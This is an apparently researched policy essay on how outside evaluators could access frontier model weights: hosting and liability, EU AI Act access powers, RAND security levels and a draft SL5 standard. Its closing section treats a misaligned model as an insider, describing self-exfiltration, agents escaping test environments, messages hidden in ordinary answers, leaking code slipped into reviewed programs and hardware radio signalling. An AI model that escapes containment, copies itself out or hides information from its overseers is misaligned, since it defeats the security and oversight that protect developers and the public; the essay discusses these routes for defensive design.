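The cost of GPUs is too small to determine who should host the enclave. Eight GPUs at $4 an hour each, the rate in the earlier example, cost about $23,000 for a 30-day month. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that a basic audit lasting weeks to a few months would cost $300,000–$600,000, so a month of GPU time is about 4–8% of that. The paper puts deeper audits lasting several months at $1 million or more, and the most demanding ones, with continuous access, at several million dollars a year.

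Who pays matters more for the evaluator's independence. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may judge the developer leniently to get more work, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that avoid this dependence. At its second-highest level of assurance, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Free GPU time from the developer seems less worrying than a fee, provided the developer can't withdraw the machines if it dislikes the findings.

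Compensation can't bring back leaked weights, so liability is useful mainly as a reason to be careful. Different hosts would respond to it differently:

- A developer that hosts its own model already bears the loss if its staff or hardware fail. It would need a contract to claim against a researcher who stole something or an operator who released it.
- A cloud company's standard contract typically caps what it owes at roughly the fees the customer has paid, which would be tiny compared with the value of the weights.
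- A government institute or national facility could promise compensation, but taxpayers would carry the risk.
- A small non-profit could make the same promise and be unable to pay.

Keeping the weights with the developer also makes it easier to prove who was at fault for a leak, because with another host the leak could have started at either organisation.

Evaluators need some protection too. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors, who have far less money than developers, might turn down work on the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. It proposes a legal safe harbour for good-faith work, provided auditors follow agreed practices and don't misuse secrets. Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers for good-faith research, along with contracts that require evaluators to delete data and report breaches. That seems fair if the waiver covers honest mistakes and unwelcome findings but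 not deliberate theft.

### Letting someone else run it

The developer could host the machines on its premises while a separate operator runs the research environment and decides who uses it. Similarly, a statistics authority in Britain accredits researchers who use data held by another body. The developer would keep the powers it needs to protect its weights.

| Task | Operator's part | Developer's part |
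|---|---|---|
| Admission | Accredits people and projects | Can object on security grounds before a deadline |
| Code review | Reads evaluators' programs and keeps them confidential | Approves the fixed software that handles the weights |
| Output clearance | Checks results against agreed limits | Sets a limit on total volume and can challenge types of result |
| Logging | Keeps sealed records of prompts and code | Monitors network traffic and the state of the machines |
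| Appeals | Explains its decision to an outside adjudicator | Does the same |

Hurel and colleagues instead make the developer responsible for all the technical security measures in their table. The developer shares responsibility for nearly all the procedural and contractual measures with the evaluator, and no third organisation has a role. The developer alone checks the evaluator's queries for patterns that suggest someone is reconstructing the model's capabilities.

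This would be a problem for an evaluator with secret questions, because the developer would probably have to read the queries to judge them. An operator could review them instead and tell the developer only when something looked suspicious. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports this kind of separation, since it calls for secure environments that prevent the audited company from observing or influencing tests.

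Finding staff would be the hardest part. An operator needs people who can recognise when a set of activations reveals too much, and many of those people work for AI developers or own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving recent employees narrow technical jobs instead of letting them lead audits, and training academics to join audit teams. The paper also notes that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see, so even an independent operator couldn't always admit the best-qualified person.

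Somebody would also have to check the operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside AI and auditing. The proposal concerns auditors in general, but the same body could accredit an enclave's operator and hear appeals. Such a body would also oversee AVERI, which the paper's lead author runs.

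Hurel and colleagues' main recommendations would help whichever organisation became the host. They want developers and evaluators to use the same names for levels of access, agree on standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access, and share what they learn from security incidents. They found no shared international standard when they wrote in May 2026. Without one, an operator might have to negotiate separate rules with each developer.

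### When the developer refuses or delays

Moving the enclave to another host doesn't force a developer to take part, because the developer still has to supply the weights and the decryption key. A neutral host can only make it harder for the developer to stop a test after it has begun.

A developer can also obstruct a test without refusing it. If an evaluator needs 10,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each, the run takes about 28 hours at a total of 100 tokens a second. At five tokens a second it takes 23 days, which is longer than most outside evaluators get before a release. Slow answers to questions and repeated requests for legal review can have the same effect. Some delays are unintentional. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside access takes up the time of staff who may have no experience of arranging it. They suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation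 and use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

A contract could set a minimum speed, give the developer two working days to object to a request, and treat silence as consent for low-risk work. For disputes, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rapid independent mediation. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"). Similarly, financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

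This remedy has two weaknesses. A developer can nearly always cite security as its reason for refusing access, so someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether that reason is genuine. An adverse report also has little effect unless customers, insurers or regulators act on it. Publishing which access each developer granted and refused would at least let outsiders see any pattern.

### What European law allows

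*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and set a deadline for the developer to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can use this power to check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the information the Office has collected isn't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union.

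Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, 3% would be €600 million.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access can include:

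- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which addresses the problem of slow machines. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

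The regulation requires access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but its access rules don't specify whether the Commission may take away a copy of the weights. Evaluators rarely need a copy, so the Commission would probably struggle to justify demanding one. Working on the developer's machines would satisfy most requests without creating another place to steal the weights from.

The Commission may also order the developer to turn off logging that would record its access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This protects secret tests much better than the terms most evaluators can negotiate. A dishonest developer could still log the tests secretly, but an enclave would let the Commission check for this. Developers also use logs to catch thieves, so the best compromise is probably for an operator to keep the logs sealed and open them only if there are signs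 of a theft.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, either from its scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. The requirement could still be awkward, because the most experienced evaluators often have such contracts, as Apollo Research does with OpenAI. Developers can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications, but they can't choose the replacement.

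The AI Office has started with milder measures. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, and these were for information rather than access to a model. It is also uncertain how far the law covers unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. That would matter a great deal for safety testing, since often only a developer's own staff can use its most capable model.

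Article 92 gives no access to university researchers unless the Commission has appointed them. The EU's voluntary code of practice covers outside evaluators more generally. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, and the Future of Life Institute lists activations, gradients, token probabilities and chains of thought among the access they may need to provide. A developer is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A standing pool of accredited evaluators would make the second exemption much harder to claim.

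Charnock and colleagues note that the code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. They match plain black-box access to current best practice, which is one of the standards the code accepts. A developer could therefore argue that it had complied without letting anyone see the model's internals.

The European Commission is now considering evaluations on developers' own premises. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The workshop's questions include how to resolve disputes over scope, when a developer may delay or redact a report, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. These are mostly questions about how to run the arrangement, and moving the hardware wouldn't answer them.

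### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have relied mainly on developers' cooperation. Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. Their description of the two bodies mentions no right to model weights. UK AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic declined to allow it.

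President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. It didn't require developers to let officials use the weights, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Governments that have no power to demand access can still use their influence as customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they require audits at a stated level of assurance before buying AI services, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Developers that wanted those contracts would then have a commercial reason to let evaluators in. The paper acknowledges that this wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to governments.

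## Outside access and the highest levels of weight security

When a developer refuses an evaluator access on security grounds, it helps to ask which attackers the developer is worried about. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
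| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | Operations that a top agency can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The same agencies on their top priorities | The handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states |

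Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks, not as a standard, and the experts it consulted disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What SL3 to SL5 require

SL3 is the first level that has to protect against the developer's own staff, so it is the first to restrict how researchers use the weights. Even authorised researchers may not read the weights file directly. They can call functions that the security team has judged hard to misuse, or run any code on a server with a tight output limit. They can also work freely on an isolated computer in a room where security staff stop anyone from carrying a storage device in or out.

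| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 on the isolated network and 20 who can make copies | No third party may reach the weights or the protected machines | Nobody works alone, whatever their authorisation |
| Interface | One of the three arrangements above | Simple dedicated hardware that takes requests to run or, if necessary, train the model | Work in person on an isolated network, or sealed devices that only run and fine-tune the model |
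| Outbound limit | For example, 1% of the weights' size a year from the limited server | For example, 5% a year over all connections, set in hardware | 50 GB a month by every route combined |
| Isolation | Dedicated machines and few copies | Machines physically separate from everything else | No outside connection, except for production |
| Confidential computing | Not on the list | Yes, when available | Yes, as at SL4 |

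For a 1 TB model, the SL4 limit is 50 GB a year, or 137 MB a day. The 1 GB a day allowed in the earlier export examples would be about seven times too high.

The SL5 limit is oddly high by comparison, at up to 600 GB a year. RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file in memory. By that rule, someone could copy out a 1 TB model within two months at 50 GB a month. SL5 keeps the SL4 limit on network connections, and several people have to approve anything that leaves. Even so, developers should treat RAND's numbers as starting points. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

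Two SL4 rules would exclude most of the outside research discussed so far. One bans third parties. The other allows the software in the hardware enclave to output only the model's response, which prevents anyone from recording activations. RAND expects some interpretability research to take place on the isolated network at SL5, so in this respect the strictest level is more permissive than SL4.

RAND was writing about theft, and the five settings it considered (training, research, internal use, public access and installation at another organisation) do not include outside evaluation. Its ban on third parties is therefore weak evidence that anyone weighed the benefits of outside evaluation and decided against allowing it.

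### A draft standard for SL5

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft standard and a roadmap among the group's main products. Nevo, who was the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort with the same goal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

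The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

Its centre is a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains "Weight Enclaves" (a third use of the word "enclave"), which are isolated groups of machines, each in a single building, that hold the weights and do all the work that needs them, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Hardware limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave, even to the rest of the isolated network. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run inside, and nobody may program there interactively.

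The draft also calls for a kind of AI processor that doesn't exist yet, one that can shut out the host by itself. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave on the main processor to do this. The draft also calls for protection against composition attacks, in which someone extracts the weights by combining operations that are harmless individually. It leaves open whether the proposed defences would work for interpretability research.

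*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies can't reach SL5 alone, because SL5 requires counterintelligence support and secure sites that only governments can provide. If so, a government may help decide which evaluators get access. That could help evaluators from its own institutes and exclude foreign ones.

### The levels developers say they meet

By their own public accounts, developers are well below SL5. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it has applied its "ASL-3" safeguards to relevant models since May 2025. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, which covers misuse as well as theft, and the announcement doesn't give an equivalent RAND level. Anthropic repeats RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and warns that some stronger safeguards may be impossible without collective action.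 Its goals include "moonshot" research into unconventional kinds of security.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, reports that the recommendations for the industry include SL4. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

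Google bases a model's security level on what the model can do. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, the standard for models that pose serious misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that, under an earlier version, Google reserved Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

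Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model to go ahead without the recommended security level if Google judges the model's security adequate for other reasons, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

These are companies' descriptions of their own policies, and their actual security may differ. But the policies matter for outside access today, because a developer that aims for SL2+ can't reasonably cite SL4's ban on third parties as a reason to reject an evaluator.

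The conflict will become more pressing if developers reach the higher security levels. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to be used mainly by a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold. Such a model might have no public interface through which outsiders could test it.

### More people, more code and more exits

The argument against combining outside access with SL4 or SL5 is that outsiders give a thief more routes to the weights, while developers at those levels are supposed to be closing routes. A spy could bribe or threaten the outsiders, their code might leak the weights, and they need a way to take out results.

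How much extra people add to the risk of theft depends on who they are. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief. With 50 employees, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. Adding six outsiders, the size of Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, raises it to 5.4%. If each outsider is ten times as likely as an employee to help a thief, it rises to 10.4%. These rates are invented, but they show that careful vetting can matter more than whether a few more people have access.

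Admitting outsiders need not lengthen the list of people with access. If RAND's limit of 50 people applies to everyone, six outsiders would take six places that staff would otherwise fill. A developer would dislike that, but its objection would concern the harm to its own research rather than security.

Vetting can also be the same for both groups. The SL5 draft has five tiers of clearance, with a detailed background form for everyone and interviews for the top two. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, can enter under continuous escort. The draft therefore has a procedure for admitting people who are not fully cleared, which RAND's SL4 lacks.

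Even equal rules would burden evaluators more. People in the third tier and above accept limits on second jobs, and those in the top tier also accept restrictions after they leave. An evaluator who tests models from several companies might be unable to agree to these terms. The draft still leaves open how to screen people who aren't American citizens. It also puts the developer in charge of clearance, so a developer could exclude a critic by citing a security concern. An independent operator or adjudicator would be a useful check on that power.

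The premise about code is weaker, at least for now. Developers' researchers constantly write new code, and RAND observes that popular debugging and interpretability tools give full access to the weights, which does not satisfy any of its three SL3 arrangements. An enclave that runs a few reviewed programs for outsiders could easily be more tightly controlled than the cluster the developer's staff use every day.

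This comparison has a limit, because a developer that reached SL5 would have tightened security on its own clusters too. The outsiders' enclave would then add risk if it held another copy of the weights in a less secure place. RAND points out that strong protection for one copy doesn't help if another copy is less protected. Outsiders should therefore use the machines that already hold the model, under the same code-signing rules as staff.

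A fixed limit on the total data that can leave doesn't rise when more people share it. If an outside team got a tenth of the SL4 allowance for a 1 TB model, it could take out about 14 MB a day, which is plenty for tables and charts. The developer's staff would keep the other nine-tenths.

But the one real difference between the two groups is that employees can leave their results on the isolated network, while evaluators eventually have to tell someone outside what they found. Limits on the volume of data leaving the network don't protect short design secrets. RAND has a separate framework for these, which covers 44 ways of stealing them and five levels of protection. An evaluator who has spent weeks inside will remember things, and no hardware can check a person's memory. The main remedies are confidentiality agreements and a review of the final report. The developer should be able to remove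 design secrets from the report, but not findings.

The argument therefore works against some forms of access, such as remote logins and copies on another host's machines, but it is much weaker against a small, cleared team working through the developer's own protected machines. SL5 rules would make the team's work slower and less private, and for some studies the delay could be as serious as being refused access.

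### Recording activations on an isolated network

Suppose three outside researchers want to know whether a model kept under the draft SL5 rules can tell when someone is testing it. They plan to run 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, record the activations from one layer, and train a probe on them. The draft has no separate rules for outside evaluators, so the answers below are based on its general rules.

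The team first writes its program outside, using a mock model, then hands over the program and the conversations on a disk because the network has no outside connection. Staff hold both in a separate area and screen them for anything that might attack the company's systems or models. They then test and sign the program, and two authorised people approve the run.

Inside the Weight Enclave, the program records about 33 GB of activations. Exporting them would use two-thirds of a year's allowance under RAND's SL4 example, so the program instead trains the probe there and sends a table of its accuracy to the wider isolated network. The researchers read the table in a protected office, with an escort and without phones. The office could be in a different city from the data centre, because the draft allows encrypted links between protected sites.

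| Request | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Record activations and train a probe inside | Yes, once staff have signed the program |
| See accuracy figures and a few short examples | Yes, within the output limit and after review |
| Try another layer or a stronger steering vector | Yes, if the signed program accepts these as settings |
| Run new code after an unexpected result | Staff must test, sign and install it |
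| Find out why a job crashed | Staff must look, and report what they can |
| Load an earlier version of the model | Staff must do it, with two people's approval |
| Program interactively beside the weights | No |
| Take home the full set of activations | No |
| Log in from the team's own office | No |

This is enough for the planned study. Follow-up work would be much slower, as in the earlier example of 40 experiments. One flexible program could again replace many separate ones, but it would make a composition attack easier, so reviewers would have good reason to insist on a narrower program.

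Keeping the test questions secret is harder still. Thiergart and colleagues treat jailbreak attempts as malicious code and include prompts and evaluation data in the screening. The filter should therefore catch a red-teamer's best material. Someone then has to read at least a sample of the flagged material before staff decide whether to let it through. If that reader works for the developer, the test is no longer double-blind.

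A hardware enclave could run the automatic filter without showing the prompts to staff, and a cleared reviewer from an independent operator could read the prompts the filter flagged. The developer would have to let that reviewer approve hostile prompts the developer had never seen. It might accept this for prompts sent to a temporary copy of the model with no tools, since a jailbreak there can produce little except text.

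Evaluators also often want the model's raw chain of thought. The draft suggests removing it from replies to reduce outbound data. Text takes up little data, so a research team could probably get an exception, or have a program score the reasoning before it is removed.

### The model as a source of leaks

Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as an insider, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. They expect defences against states to cover much of this danger, and leave measures specific to it for later versions. Anthropic similarly plans to search its development records for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

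In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Outside evaluators have to take this risk seriously because their tests are often meant to provoke the behaviour that security staff fear.

A language model normally can't read its own weight file without a tool that can reach the file or a flaw in the surrounding software. Asking the model questions and recording its activations gives it neither, so the example above is fairly safe in this respect. A test in which the model writes and runs programs is riskier. The draft proposes running such programs in confined environments outside the Weight Enclave. A model that escaped would still have to get past the enclave's boundary to reach the weights, and it would be on a network with no way out. For this kind of test, an isolated network is better for both the evaluator and the developer.

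The model's text is the other route. A model that helps with AI research may have learned valuable methods, and it could hide them in ordinary-looking answers that a researcher unknowingly takes out of the enclave. This would work only if someone outside knew how to read the message. The team can lower the risk by exporting scores instead of transcripts where possible, and by having a reviewer paraphrase the examples that go into its report. Paraphrasing would destroy most codes that depend on exact wording, though it would also make the examples less useful as evidence.

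Evaluators should also avoid using the model under test to write or review the programs that study it. A hostile model could insert code that leaks information into a program that people then sign. A weaker model, or one from another developer, would be a safer assistant, provided it could run inside the isolated network.

Thiergart and colleagues consider a model that varies its computation to make the hardware emit a readable radio signal, and they cite this as one reason to put the machines in shielded racks. Such an attack is speculative, and a developer at today's security levels has more ordinary gaps to close first.
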